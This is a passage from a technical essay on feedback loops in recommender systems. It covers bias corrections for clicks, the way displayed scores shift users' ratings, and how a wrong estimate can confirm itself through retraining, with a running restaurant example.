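where click is 1 or 0. In first place α is 0.33 and β is 0.65, so each click counts for about 1.06 and each display without a click counts for about −1.97. An irrelevant result gets 65 clicks in 100 displays, and its clicks and penalties cancel to zero. A relevant one gets 98 clicks and averages 1. These are the same two steps as in the restaurant formula, and they have the same cost. Dividing by 0.33 triples the noise.

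The researchers tested the correction on two public collections of about 30,000 search queries each, in which experts had labeled the relevance of each result. They trained a mediocre ranking on 20 queries, simulated up to 8 million clicks on its results, and trained new rankings on the clicks. The naive learner stopped improving after about 300,000 clicks. Propensity weighting did better, and the method of Agarwal and colleagues did better still, but both remained clearly worse than a ranking trained on the true labels. With more than a million clicks, the affine correction beat all three methods, and it came close to the ideal ranking when attention fell gently with rank. When attention fell steeply, it was still improving at 8 million clicks. With few clicks, it did no better than the older methods and sometimes slightly worse, probably because of the extra noise.

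The researchers generated the simulated clicks with the same formula that the correction reverses, so the test shows that the method works when users behave as the model assumes, but not that real users behave that way.

*Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that α and β can represent all three distortions. Both are zero for options that the system never shows, their sum falls with rank as attention falls, and a larger β near the top represents trust. The correction still can't remove selection bias, because it divides by α, which is zero for options never shown.

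### Estimating trust from the log

The affine correction needs α and β, just as the restaurant formula needs k. In 2020 the usual method was to estimate them together with relevance from the same clicks. Vardasbi and colleagues found that rankings trained with estimated values were nearly as good as those trained with the true ones, even though the estimates of α were often too low. One likely reason is that multiplying every α by the same factor leaves the order of the results unchanged.

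Errors in β are more serious. If the analyst in the example above sets β for first place at 0.55 instead of 0.65, an irrelevant result there appears to have a relevance of 0.30. Vardasbi, de Rijke and Markov (2021), in *Mixture-Based Correction for Position and Trust Bias in Counterfactual Learning to Rank*, showed that the affine correction stays biased even with unlimited data if its values for α and β are wrong. They also described the usual approach as circular, because estimating α and β well requires a good estimate of relevance, which α and β were supposed to provide.

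Their alternative groups all the results that have appeared at one rank into two clusters by click rate, and treats one cluster as relevant and the other as irrelevant. In simulations, it matched or beat the affine correction and trained far faster. It works only if the clusters are clearly separate. That assumption may be reasonable for web pages that either answer a question or don't, but it is less reasonable for restaurants, where most differences in taste are a matter of degree.

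Oosterhuis found that corrections that adjust clicks one at a time can be unbiased only if the chance of a click is an affine function of relevance. The logit model is not affine, so no such correction is guaranteed to recover Nora's values from her picks. The restaurant formula avoids this limit by using long-run shares and a full model of her choices. However, Oosterhuis also warns that although the correct values give a fitted model the best possible fit to the clicks, other values may fit equally well.

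Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, worked out when this happens in *two-tower models*, which companies including Airbnb and Yandex have used for search. One part of the model predicts how relevant an item is, and the other predicts the effect of circumstances such as rank. The model adds the two predictions and converts the sum into a click probability. The system uses only the relevance part to build the next ranking.

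If the trattoria is always first and the noodle bar always second, such a model can't separate value from rank. Adding any amount to the effect of first place and subtracting it from the trattoria's value leaves every prediction the same. If one of the restaurants appears in both places, the same adjustment changes some predictions, so the model can separate the two. Not every restaurant has to appear at every rank, as long as the restaurants that appear at more than one rank link all the ranks together. Alternatively, similar restaurants can appear at different ranks, if the model gives them similar values.

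Hager and colleagues checked this with a million simulated search sessions. A model that learned a separate value for each search result failed without random swaps. Models that predicted relevance from a result's features, and had the same form as the simulated behaviour, recovered the rank effects from a completely fixed ranking. When the researchers withheld some of the features or used too simple a model, the estimates were wrong, and a less random ranking made them worse. If the ranking contained some randomness, weighting prevented this worsening but didn't remove the original error.

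Users' trust in the system is a likely source of such errors. The rank part of the model can account for trust as well as attention, but it adds the same amount for every option in first place. The formula for k implies that users should rely more on the system when they know little about an option. Unfamiliar restaurants at the top of the list would therefore get a larger boost than the model allows for, and the excess would inflate their estimated value.

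The condition also applies to displayed scores. The learner can separate a restaurant's value from the effect of its score only if the log contains similar restaurants with different scores. This condition fails if the assistant computes its scores from the same features that the learner uses to judge similarity, because restaurants with identical features then always get identical scores.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a stronger impossibility result for a different case. A person repeatedly chooses among options that succeed or fail and learns from the outcomes, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose the person recognizes every success but has a fixed bias that makes them mistake half of all failures for successes. A restaurant that serves a good meal on 40 percent of evenings will then seem good on 70 percent. An unbiased person in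 a city where the restaurant really is good on 70 percent of evenings would make the same choices with the same probabilities. The observer's odds on which of the two people they are watching therefore never change, however long they watch.

The apparent success rate is again an affine function of the real one, in this example 0.5 × real rate + 0.5. An assistant has an advantage over this observer because it has access to the scores it displayed and can use changes in them. It loses that advantage if the scores never vary independently of true value.

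Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer who can deliberately make options fail can detect a bias that grows with the user's confidence. But the same test can miss a fixed bias. For example, a person who overlooks some successes but never misreads a failure responds to a run of failures exactly as an unbiased person does.

In *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model*, Ramirez Milian and Oosterhuis (2026) estimate a range of plausible values for relevance and for attention, because many combinations of the two can explain the same clicks. In simulations, their ranges were centered on the true probability that a user looks at each rank, while a conventional model's estimates were too low for the first three ranks. They acknowledge that their training method could in theory shrink the ranges to single points, so the widths are only a rough guide to uncertainty. The model covers only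 position bias. Including trust would add another unknown at each rank, which should widen the ranges.

The method of Gong and colleagues corrects for both position bias and trust bias. During training, it penalizes a model for any information about exposure or trust in its relevance estimates. On simulated clicks with both biases, it scored 0.740 on a common 0-to-1 measure of ranking quality, against 0.715 for a method that corrects only for position. With position bias alone, it scored 0.756, and the best competitor scored 0.751. The method seems to help more when trust bias is present, but the researchers set how much the simulated users trusted the ranking.

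### Adjusting for the system's earlier estimates

The corrections so far treat the log as a single batch. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* considers a system that retrains after every round, and proposes adjusting for the estimates that produced each round's recommendations.

The method estimates what ratings would look like if something other than the system's past estimates had decided the recommendations. It weights each rating by the inverse of the probability that the system, given its estimates at the time, would recommend that item to that user. If the assistant had a 90 percent chance of recommending the trattoria last Friday and a 10 percent chance of recommending the noodle bar, a rating of the noodle bar counts nine times as much as a rating of the trattoria. A system that chooses partly at random can calculate these probabilities exactly,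 but it has to estimate the chance that a user looked at something.

The basic version requires every possible set of recommendations to have some chance of occurring. Real systems often break this rule, for instance by never recommending the same film twice. The full method therefore uses ratings from rounds when the recommendation was possible. It assumes that a user's response to a recommendation doesn't change over time, and that recommending one item doesn't affect the ratings of others in the same round.

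In a simulated system with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the predicted ratings had a mean squared error of 2.00 without correction. The best earlier correction reduced this to 1.90, and the new method reduced it to 1.82.

All of this assumes that the system's estimates affect ratings only by determining which items it recommends, as in the method's causal diagram. A user who sees an item with a predicted score of 8 would have to respond exactly as if the score were 6, so the scores can have no information effect. Inclusion could still affect ratings, but the method would treat that effect as part of the user's response to the item, so it would estimate the value of a recommended restaurant instead of θ.

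In the example of the two equal restaurants, the assistant recommends both every Friday, so both probabilities are 1, all the weights are equal, and the false gap of 1.6 remains. The assumption that recommendations don't affect each other also fits ratings better than picks. If Nora can eat only one dinner, adding a restaurant to the menu takes picks from the others.

The method could in principle cover scores if its definition of a recommendation included the displayed score. Each restaurant would then need some chance of appearing with each score. Few companies would want to show a good restaurant with a bad score, and users who discovered the practice might trust the scores less, which would change k.

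### Confounding in everyday engineering

A recommender's operators can know everything that went into a recommendation, an advantage that most causal research lacks. In *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), who work at the advertising company Criteo, argue that companies routinely waste this advantage. The mistakes they describe are easy to make.

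Suppose half of an assistant's users are vegetarians. Meat eaters pick a certain steakhouse 60 percent of the time when they see it, and vegetarians 5 percent. The assistant's model uses a diet feature, and the assistant shows the steakhouse only to meat eaters. Its engineers then remove that feature and retrain the model on yesterday's log. Because the log contains only meat eaters' responses to the steakhouse, the new model predicts that all users will pick it 60 percent of the time, when the true average is 32.5 percent. It will therefore rank the steakhouse above a noodle bar that both groups pick 40 percent of the time.

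In the simulation by Merkov and colleagues, the click rate fell on the day after a similar change and recovered the day after that. By then the system had made a day's recommendations without the dropped feature, so the new log no longer contained the confounding. The problem lasts longer in an A/B test, in which a company gives two versions of its system to separate groups of users. If only one version uses diet and both learn from a shared log, the version without diet keeps learning from recommendations that depended on it. That version performs worse than it should for as long as the test runs, so the company will overestimate the value of the diet feature. Training each version on its own log solves this, but leaves each with less data.

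Dividing work between teams can have the same effect. One team may predict whether Nora opens a restaurant's page and another whether she books a table after opening it. If the teams use different features, each model omits something that helped decide what she saw. Merkov and colleagues recommend fitting one model with all the features first. If the final system has to be simpler, engineers should simplify the rule that makes the recommendations rather than the model that learns from the data.

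The same reasoning applies to the score Nora saw, which also affected her pick and which the assistant also knew. If the assistant's engineers keep her picks but discard the scores, they can't subtract the signal later, even if they learn the value of k.

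## How predictions shift the ratings people give afterwards

If Nora's picks are unreliable evidence, the assistant could wait until she has eaten and ask how she liked the meal. By then she knows much more about the trattoria. If she is as sure of her own opinion as a regular customer would be, the weight she should give the assistant's score falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and a score that is two points too high should move her opinion by 0.4 points instead of 1.6.

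A rating should therefore be better evidence than a pick, but using ratings doesn't completely remove the feedback loop. Selection bias remains, because Nora can only rate restaurants she has tried. As Chen and colleagues point out, people also choose what they expect to like, so the missing ratings differ from the ones a system collects.

A predicted score can also shift the rating a user gives after trying an item, if the user saw the score before rating it. Adomavicius and colleagues call this shift *preference pollution*.

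### Raising and lowering the predictions

*Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) describes an early experiment in which people rated films they had already rated once. They mostly repeated their old ratings when they saw no prediction, but tended to move toward a "prediction" displayed one point above or below the old rating. Users could detect systems that manipulated predictions, so a company could not count on manipulating them unnoticed.

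These people were remembering films they had seen, perhaps years before, and may have used the prediction to fill gaps in their memory. Adomavicius, Bockstedt, Curley and Zhang therefore tested ratings of things people had just watched or read. They described three experiments in a paper for the *RecSys 2011 Workshop on Human Decision Making in Recommender Systems* (edited by Felfernig, Chen and Mandl).

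The first experiment used one episode of a little-known sitcom, and the analysis covers 206 people who had not seen it before. The researchers told most of them that a recommender system had predicted they would rate it either 1.5 or 4.5 out of 5. The researchers had made up both numbers and assigned them at random. Some saw the number before the episode and others saw it afterwards, just before giving their own rating.

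In the second experiment, 197 other people first rated TV shows they knew. A real recommender then chose each person a show they hadn't seen, with a predicted rating near the middle of the scale. The researchers displayed that prediction unchanged, raised it by 1.5 stars, lowered it by 1.5 stars or left it out.

In the third experiment, 61 people each rated 50 jokes and then read 40 more with a predicted rating beside each. Ten of these predictions were genuine. The researchers had moved the other 30 up or down by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 stars.

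In every row of the table, the low and high scores are three stars apart. The sitcom rows show average ratings, and the other two rows show how far the average rating was from the recommender's original prediction.

| What people rated | Low score displayed | High score displayed | Shift per star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitcom, score displayed before watching | 2.78 | 3.48 | 0.23 |
| Sitcom, score displayed after watching | 2.88 | 3.43 | 0.18 |
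| Recommended TV show | −0.12 | +0.40 | 0.17 |
| Jokes | −0.53 | +0.53 | 0.35 |

Adomavicius and colleagues report that the effect also occurs with films and songs, and they give its general size as 0.35 stars for each star of change in the displayed score, but that figure comes from the joke experiment. The shift for television was only half to two thirds as large, perhaps because 20 minutes of a show leave a firmer impression than a joke does. In the joke experiment, the correlation between the change in the displayed score and the shift in the rating averaged 0.37, but it ranged from −0.27 to 0.87 across people.

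### What a polluted rating does to the estimate

Suppose the shift works like the signal weight, so that Nora's rating is

rating = (1 − p) × true value + p × displayed score,

where p is the shift per point. The trattoria is worth 6 to her and the assistant displays an 8. With p = 0.35 she rates it 6.7, and with p = 0.2, close to the television figures, she rates it 6.4. The noodle bar, worth 6 and displayed as 6, gets a 6. A naive learner that used her picks found a false gap of 1.6 points between the two restaurants. Using her ratings reduces the false gap to 0.7 or 0.4, a large improvement.

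Pollution also makes the assistant look more accurate than it is. It predicted 8 and Nora reported 6.7, so it appears to have missed by 1.3 points when it missed by 2. The joke experiment suggests that the effect is smaller in practice. The gaps between ratings and genuine predictions had a standard deviation of 0.97 stars when people saw the predictions and 1.07 when they didn't, a reduction of about 9 percent, compared with 35 percent in Nora's case. Much of the spread probably comes from people using the scale inconsistently, which showing them a prediction doesn't correct.

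An assistant that knew p could subtract the score's influence, as it could with k. Noise would be less of a problem, because the assistant would divide by 0.65 instead of 0.2. But p varies between people. If Nora's neighbor ignores scores and rates the trattoria 6, a correction that assumes p = 0.35 turns his rating into (6 − 0.35 × 8) / 0.65 ≈ 4.9. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) calls this kind of correction "very problematic", most likely because displayed scores affect different users and items so differently. Researchers have to rely mainly on simulation to study whether the remaining errors build up over many rounds.

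### Paying for songs

People in a laboratory have little reason to rate a sitcom carefully, so the shift might reflect a lack of effort. To test this, the same team asked people to buy digital songs at prices they named themselves, from 0 to 99 cents. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* (2018) reports three such experiments. The first used random scores, and the second used real predictions that the researchers had raised or lowered. In the third, participants had to listen to a sample of each song before naming a price.

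The displayed score affected how much people would pay in all three. Each extra star raised that amount by almost 20 percent, according to the 2022 review by Adomavicius and colleagues.

Someone who has heard a sample once doesn't know how the song will sound after twenty plays, so a high score could reasonably persuade them that they will come to like it. The prices people gave are therefore partly forecasts, and fall somewhere between Nora's picks and her ratings. Carelessness is a poor explanation when people are spending money, and they can't have simply copied the number, because the score was in stars and the answer in cents.

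### Lists without scores

The team then tested lists of top picks, the other common way of recommending things. They could not compare high scores with low ones here, and a list of the worst picks would not have been realistic, so they compared lists labeled as top recommendations with unlabeled lists. *Effects of Personalized and Aggregate Top-N Recommendation Lists on User Preference Ratings* (2021) reports that in three laboratory experiments the label produced no discernible shift in later ratings, whether the lists were personal recommendations or based on everyone's average ratings. When the researchers added numerical scores to the lists, the usual shift returned.

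A label such as "top pick" could still have a small effect that went undetected. If it raises a person's expectation by half a star, the television figures imply that the rating would shift by only about 0.1 stars. Still, the shift returned when the scores did, which suggests that most of the distortion comes from the number.

This result may seem to conflict with the evidence that recommendations change what people choose. MovieLens showed predicted ratings beside its top picks, so that experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a list. But labels without scores can also affect decisions. *How and when ranking-based recommendations induce higher willingness-to-pay* (2024) found in three studies that online shoppers thought a product was of higher quality, and were willing to pay more for it, when its recommendation label was based on a ranking than when it had another kind of recommendation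 label.

The two findings are compatible because people choose an item before they try it and rate it afterwards. Before dinner, the trattoria's place on the list may be most of what Nora knows about it. By the time she rates the meal, she has eaten it, and the trattoria's place on the list is only minor evidence. A list can also change her choice just by showing her a restaurant.

Hiding the scores would therefore stop them from influencing Nora's ratings, but it wouldn't make those ratings representative. A list with no scores could still lead her to the trattoria for fifty Fridays. Even if she gave it an honest 6 every time, the assistant would have no ratings of the noodle bar.

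### Report, belief or taste

When Nora sees an 8 and rates the trattoria 6.7 instead of 6, at least three things could have happened. Her *report* may have changed, because she started from the 8 on her screen when she chose a number, even though she still thinks the meal was a 6. Her *belief* may have changed, because the score led her to believe that the kitchen was having an off night and the place is really better than her meal. Or her *taste* may have changed, because expecting a good meal made her enjoy it more.

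The best evidence that a predicted score changes the ratings people report comes from the group who saw the score only after the sitcom had ended. The score couldn't have changed how much they laughed, yet high and low scores still produced ratings 0.55 stars apart, compared with 0.70 for people who saw the score before watching. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, found a larger shift when the score and the requested rating had the same format, which is hard to explain if the score affects only beliefs or enjoyment.

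Ratings may shift even when people see no prediction. *Anchoring Bias in Online Voting* (2012) found that people on MovieLens and WikiLens tend to follow a low or high rating with another like it. Some of this pattern could come from people rating similar films in a row, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment.

If a prediction changed only the rating people report, and not what they think of the show, its source shouldn't matter. The researchers told some of the sitcom viewers that the system was in its early stages and that its prediction was tentative. For these viewers, the gap between the high and low groups fell to 0.25 stars and was no longer statistically significant. The journal version, *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), concludes that the effect depends on how reliable the system seems, and so does not come purely from seeing a number. That would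 fit a change in belief, since people should learn less from an unreliable source.

The evidence for this is weaker than the conclusion suggests. The gap fell by 0.45 stars, but the standard deviations in the workshop paper imply a standard error of about 0.35 for that fall, so it could easily be due to chance. The comparison between seeing the score before the episode and seeing it afterwards is about as imprecise, so it can't rule out that some of the effect came from a changed viewing experience.

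The size of the shift for jokes also counts against the idea that people are only updating their beliefs sensibly. For a weight of 0.35 to be right, people's uncertainty about how much they liked a joke they had just read would need to be about 73 percent as large as the typical error of the system's prediction, and few people are that unsure. In another joke experiment, which the 2022 review describes, people saw a personal prediction, an average rating from other users, or both. Each number alone shifted ratings by a similar amount, and showing both shifted them no further. If people had treated the numbers as separate, equally good evidence, a weight of 0.35 on one number should have risen to about 0.52 on the two combined. People may have thought the two numbers contained overlapping information, or they may have needed only one number as a starting point for their own rating.

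The evidence that tastes change is the weakest. People who enjoyed a sample more would pay more for the song, so the song prices fit this explanation, but they fit a change in belief equally well. If high expectations alone improved the experience, lists of top picks should also have raised ratings at least slightly.

Outside the laboratory, high expectations can instead lower ratings. *Quality Disclosures and Disappointment* examined MovieLens ratings around the Academy Award nominations from 1995 to 2019. Users who rated a film after its nomination gave it significantly lower ratings than similar users who had rated it before. The drop was more than 7 percent of the gap between nominated films and the others before the nominations. IESE Business School's *Cheap and cheerful?* (November 2025) described a study that reached a similar conclusion, that experiences with lower ratings often surprise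 people pleasantly.

The reversal may occur because a nomination, unlike a predicted score, leads viewers to expect a great film without suggesting a number of stars. They then compare the film with a high standard and have no number to copy. The ratings also don't record when people watched the film, so the nomination may have influenced some people after they had seen it. Neither study repeats the laboratory experiments with a real recommender. Chen and colleagues, writing in November 2026, still cite the experiments from 2003 and 2013 for the claim that displayed predictions shift ratings toward the predicted score.

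### Which value is the true one?

If only Nora's report or belief moved, the trattoria is still worth 6 to her and the assistant has measured it badly. A change in taste is harder to deal with. Suppose the displayed 8 made her enjoy the meal more, so that her evening was worth 6.7. The assistant's rating then accurately records how much she enjoyed it, but it is still the wrong number for θ, the restaurant's worth judged without the system's signal, and no one observed an evening without that signal.

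The phrase "without the system's signal" also becomes ambiguous, because it could mean that Nora sees no score tonight or that she never saw one. If a year of high scores has led her to love Italian food, hiding tonight's score won't restore the preferences she would have had without those scores.

Ratings depend on circumstances even without a recommender. *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (2023) advises against treating a rating as a single measure of a person's true preference, because it varies with the wording of the question, the rater's mood, the available reference points and the time since the experience. A system could collect every rating under the same condition, such as a week after the experience with no score shown. That would make θ measurable, but a different condition could give a different θ.

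A delay would also help distinguish the three explanations. A number that Nora merely copied should matter less once she has forgotten it, while a real change in taste should last. The closest evidence comes from *Do Social Explanations Work?* (2013), in which people read explanations based on musicians' popularity or on friends' tastes, then said how likely they were to listen to each musician. The explanations affected those answers, but when people listened to the music and rated it a few days later, the ratings didn't differ significantly between explanations. Their correlation with the earlier answers was only 0.17. The paper attributes this to the delay, but listening to the music could have had the same effect, and the explanations contained no predicted ratings. Adomavicius and colleagues list whether the shift lasts a day, a week or a month among the questions researchers have barely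 studied.

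## When a wrong estimate confirms itself

Nora's assistant rates the trattoria two points too high, which makes her more likely to pick it and raises the rating she gives it. Next Friday the assistant learns from her picks and ratings and shows a new score, which influences her again. Whether the error fades depends on how strongly the score influences her, which data the assistant learns from, and whether it keeps showing her the alternatives.

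### One error over many rounds

The following model is an illustration, with no noise. Each Friday the assistant displays its estimate m of the trattoria, and the value it then infers from Nora's behaviour is

data = (1 − k)θ + km.

Nora always sees the trattoria, and k and θ never change. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) derives the same form for a user's opinion, which is a weighted average of the user's initial opinion and the first recommendation.

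Suppose the assistant refits its estimate every week using only the newest data. Subtracting θ from both sides of the formula shows that the error, m − θ, is multiplied by k each week. With θ = 6 and k = 0.8, an estimate of 8 becomes 7.6, then 7.28, then 7.02. The error halves about every three weeks, and after ten weeks it is about 0.2.

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues studied this kind of retraining in general. They call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own use produces, so retraining returns the same model. They proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to a change in the model and the measure of error is well behaved. With squared error and the formula above, the first condition is that k is below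 1. The stable estimate is then θ, so the assistant ends up with the right answer even though it never corrects for its influence.

Many systems learn from their whole history instead. Suppose the assistant averages all its data and counts its initial estimate as one observation. In round n, the new observation is closer to the truth than the current estimate by a fraction 1 − k of the error, but it is only one of n + 1 numbers in the average. So

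new error = old error × (1 − (1 − k)/(n + 1)).

Over many rounds, the product of these factors shrinks roughly as n to the power −(1 − k), so halving the error takes 2 to the power 1/(1 − k) times as much data. That is twice as much if k is 0, four times as much if k is 0.5, and 32 times as much if k is 0.8.

The table shows what remains of an initial error of two points.

| Fridays | Newest data only, k = 0.8 | All data, k = 0.8 | All data, k = 0.35 | All data, k = 0 |
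|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.60 | 1.80 | 1.35 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.82 | 1.53 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 1.32 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| 52 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 520 | 0.00 | 0.61 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

With k = 0.8 and all the data, half the error is left after a year, and it takes about 32 years to halve again. The error shrinks this slowly because the old data contain the assistant's larger early errors. If ratings shift as much as they did in the joke experiment (k = 0.35), the error is small within a year.

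The same rate appears in urn models, where an imaginary container gains one black or white ball per round. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, reviews the case where the chance of adding a black ball is a + b × the current share of black balls. For b below 1, the share's distance from its resting point shrinks as the number of balls raised to the power −(1 − b). Replacing b with k gives the result above.

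The model leaves out the noise in real data, so it makes learning from only the newest data look better than it is. If each round adds independent noise, the estimate of an assistant that learns this way never settles. At k = 0.8, it varies about 1.7 times as much as the noise in the data, because noise in one round influences the next. Pooling data from all rounds averages the noise out, but the effect of an unusual evening in the first month fades as slowly as the initial error. A company that retrains on, for example, the last three months of data has both problems to some degree.

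If k is 1, the data equal m whatever m is, so an estimate of 8 produces data of 8 and an estimate of 3 would produce data of 3. Each is a *self-confirming estimate*, a wrong estimate that more learning doesn't correct because the data it produces agree with it. For k to be 1, Nora would need to have no impression of her own. That is nearly true for a restaurant she has never heard of, but not at all true for one where she has just eaten.

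For a single restaurant, k should fall as Nora gets to know the place. In the earlier example it was 0.2 after a dozen visits, and at that value the assistant needs only about 2.4 times as much data to halve its error. The slow case is more realistic for a broader estimate, such as how much she likes Italian food, if the assistant keeps sending her to Italian places she doesn't know.

θ, the other quantity held fixed, may also change. *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models a user whose real interest in an item can rise with each click and fall each time the user sees the item and ignores it. The paper proves that under mild conditions, interest in an item that the system never stops showing will drift arbitrarily far from where it began, even if the system chooses at random. An estimate that was too high could then become correct because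 Nora's taste had changed. The rest of this section keeps θ fixed.

### Why the system's own accuracy check misleads

The assistant can check its work by comparing each prediction with the data that follow. As with polluted ratings, the gap it measures is too small:

data − m = (1 − k)(θ − m),

which is only a fraction 1 − k of the true error. When the assistant overrates the trattoria by two points and k is 0.8, it measures a miss of 0.4. After a year of pooling, the true error is 0.97 and the measured one is 0.19. At k = 1 the measured error is always zero.

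Noise makes the problem even harder to detect. Suppose the data also vary by about one point from week to week for unrelated reasons. An assistant with no error would have a typical (root mean square) miss of 1.00, while one that is wrong by two points would have a miss of 1.08. Few engineers would investigate that difference. Without the score's influence, the second assistant's miss would have been 2.24.

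The check can also rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose a company tests a rival model on the current assistant's log, and the rival correctly estimates the trattoria at 6. The log's value is 7.6, so the rival misses by 1.6 and the current assistant by 0.4, which makes the correct model look four times as inaccurate as the wrong one. In general, the current system's measured error is 1 − k times its true error, and a perfect rival's is k times that same true error, so the wrong system wins whenever k is above 0.5. If the company used ratings with a shift of 0.35 per star, the rival would win, with an error of 0.7 to the current assistant's 1.3. It would also win if each system showed its own scores to separate users, since a correct score of 6 would produce data of 6.

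More sophisticated tests don't necessarily help. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that actively shape the data and still make predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes, meaning that no efficient test on the outcomes could tell the two apart. The paper then discusses whether such predictors are valuable, which is a separate question. A forecast can closely match what happened and still poorly describe what would have happened without it.

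### Options that the system stops showing

So far Nora has always seen the trattoria, so the assistant's data about it has kept improving. But suppose the assistant recommends only the restaurant with the highest estimate. The trattoria is worth 6 and has an estimate of 8. The noodle bar is worth 7, but the assistant underestimates it at 5. Over the weeks, the trattoria's estimate falls toward 6 but never reaches 5, so the assistant never recommends the noodle bar and never corrects its estimate.

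This error is permanent even if k is 0, because the noodle bar's estimate is below the true value of the restaurant that the assistant does show. If the noodle bar's estimate were 6.5, the trattoria's estimate would eventually drop below it and the assistant would try the noodle bar. Influence determines how long that takes. With all the data pooled, it takes four weeks at k = 0 and about 28 years at k = 0.8. The second case is not strictly lock-in, but the effect on Nora is nearly the same.

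If the assistant overrates a restaurant, it shows the restaurant and collects data that correct the mistake. But if it underrates one badly enough, it doesn't show that restaurant and so gets no data to correct the estimate.

The economists Levine and Fudenberg (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, use that term for a state in which each player in a game acts in the best way given his beliefs, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens in actual play. Beliefs about moves that nobody makes can be wrong, because nothing the players observe will contradict them. Here the assistant is right about the trattoria and wrong about the noodle bar, and because it shows only the trattoria, it doesn't discover its mistake.

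Statisticians study the same difficulty as a *bandit problem*, named after slot machines. A learner repeatedly chooses one of several options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the one it chose. Trying an uncertain option can mean a lower payoff now but may bring useful information later. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, applied this to a shop choosing between prices. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, summarize the result as showing that even a seller who follows the best possible policy may never learn what demand is like. Because such a seller values future revenue less than present revenue, at some point another test may not be worth its cost. This outcome is called *incomplete learning*.

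Incomplete learning is therefore not always a mistake by the seller. It is harder to justify in a recommender that never counts the value of information. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) analyzes such a learner, called greedy because it always picks the option that currently looks best. Suppose Nora enjoys the noodle bar on 80 percent of visits and the trattoria on 50 percent, and the assistant sends her to each once. There is a 10 percent chance (0.2 × 0.5) that the noodle bar disappoints her and the trattoria doesn't. The noodle bar's average is then 0, and the trattoria's average will always stay above 0 because of that first good visit, so the assistant never tries the better restaurant again.

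Slivkins and colleagues also worked out exactly when this can happen, for any finite set of possible worlds that the learner considers. A greedy learner can get stuck if, in one of the other possible worlds, the inferior option has the same average payoff as it really has but is the best option. Suppose the trattoria pleases Nora half the time. If the noodle bar might please her only 30 percent of the time, the trattoria could be the best option, and no number of visits to it will show otherwise.

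If the assistant had been told that the two percentages add up to 130, learning that the trattoria's is 50 would let it work out that the noodle bar's is 80, and it would switch. Recommenders rarely have that kind of information, but they do have some about the circumstances of each choice. A greedy learner can succeed if those circumstances vary enough and payoffs depend on them in a simple way. If Nora sometimes wants a quick meal alone and sometimes has six guests, the assistant may rank the noodle bar first often enough to learn about it by accident. The researchers also note that large-scale experiments have had mixed results, and that the proved chance of getting stuck may be very small.

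A learner can stop learning about an option even if it tries that option every day. In an example from Harrison and colleagues, a seller knows that the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. At a price of 1, both formulas give 50 percent. If the seller thinks the second formula has a two-thirds chance of being right, the weighted average of the two is 1 − 0.5p, and the price with the highest expected revenue is exactly 1. Every sale or failure at that price is equally likely under both formulas, so the seller's belief never changes and the price stays at 1. The best price is about 0.78 if the first formula is right and about 1.33 if the second is, so the seller loses 6 to 8 percent of revenue without learning which formula is right. Harrison and colleagues show that a seller who looks only one sale ahead can drift toward this price and stay there. Two modified policies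 avoid it, and the total revenue they lose stays limited however long the seller continues.

### Picks that the system counts without regard to the menu

An assistant can also go wrong by treating the number of times Nora picked a restaurant as a measure of how much she likes it, without accounting for how often it was offered. Suppose she likes the trattoria and the noodle bar equally and ignores scores, so k is 0. Each Friday the assistant suggests one of them, with a probability equal to its share of her past picks. Since either would be fine, she goes where it suggests.

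This is the classical *Pólya urn*, in which someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the assistant starts with one pick for each restaurant and happens to suggest the trattoria first, the trattoria then has two picks out of three and a 67 percent chance of being next. The early picks matter most because the total is still small. As the total grows, each restaurant's share of the picks settles at a random level. Franchini notes that when the urn starts with one ball of each colour, the draws behave as if someone had first chosen a fixed probability at random from 0 to 1. Nora therefore has a 50 percent chance of ending up at one of the restaurants on more than three Fridays in four, although she has no preference between them.

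The Pólya urn is the k = 1 case, except that the influence comes through exposure rather than Nora's judgement. As in that case, the model no longer applies if the influence is incomplete. Suppose she ignores the suggestion on one Friday in five and flips a coin instead. The chance that she picks the trattoria is then 0.1 + 0.8 × its current share, so its share returns to 50 percent, as slowly as in the pooled model with k = 0.8.

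Many systems put the most popular item first every time, so they favour the leader more strongly than an ordinary urn does, where an option's chance of being drawn is proportional to its count. *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (2023) covers urns in which that chance grows faster or slower than proportionally. The shares converge to a fixed limit if it grows significantly more slowly, but one option eventually takes every draw if it grows significantly faster.

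Lock-in can also be partial. Franchini describes a market in which each customer asks three randomly chosen earlier customers what they bought. Nora's assistant could similarly look at three random past Fridays and suggest the restaurant she chose on most of them. If she follows the suggestion 80 percent of the time and otherwise goes to the other restaurant, her picks return to an even split. If she follows it 90 percent of the time, the even split is unstable, and one restaurant ends up with about 85 percent of her visits. The threshold is five sixths, or about 83 percent, and below it even strong influence only delays the even split.

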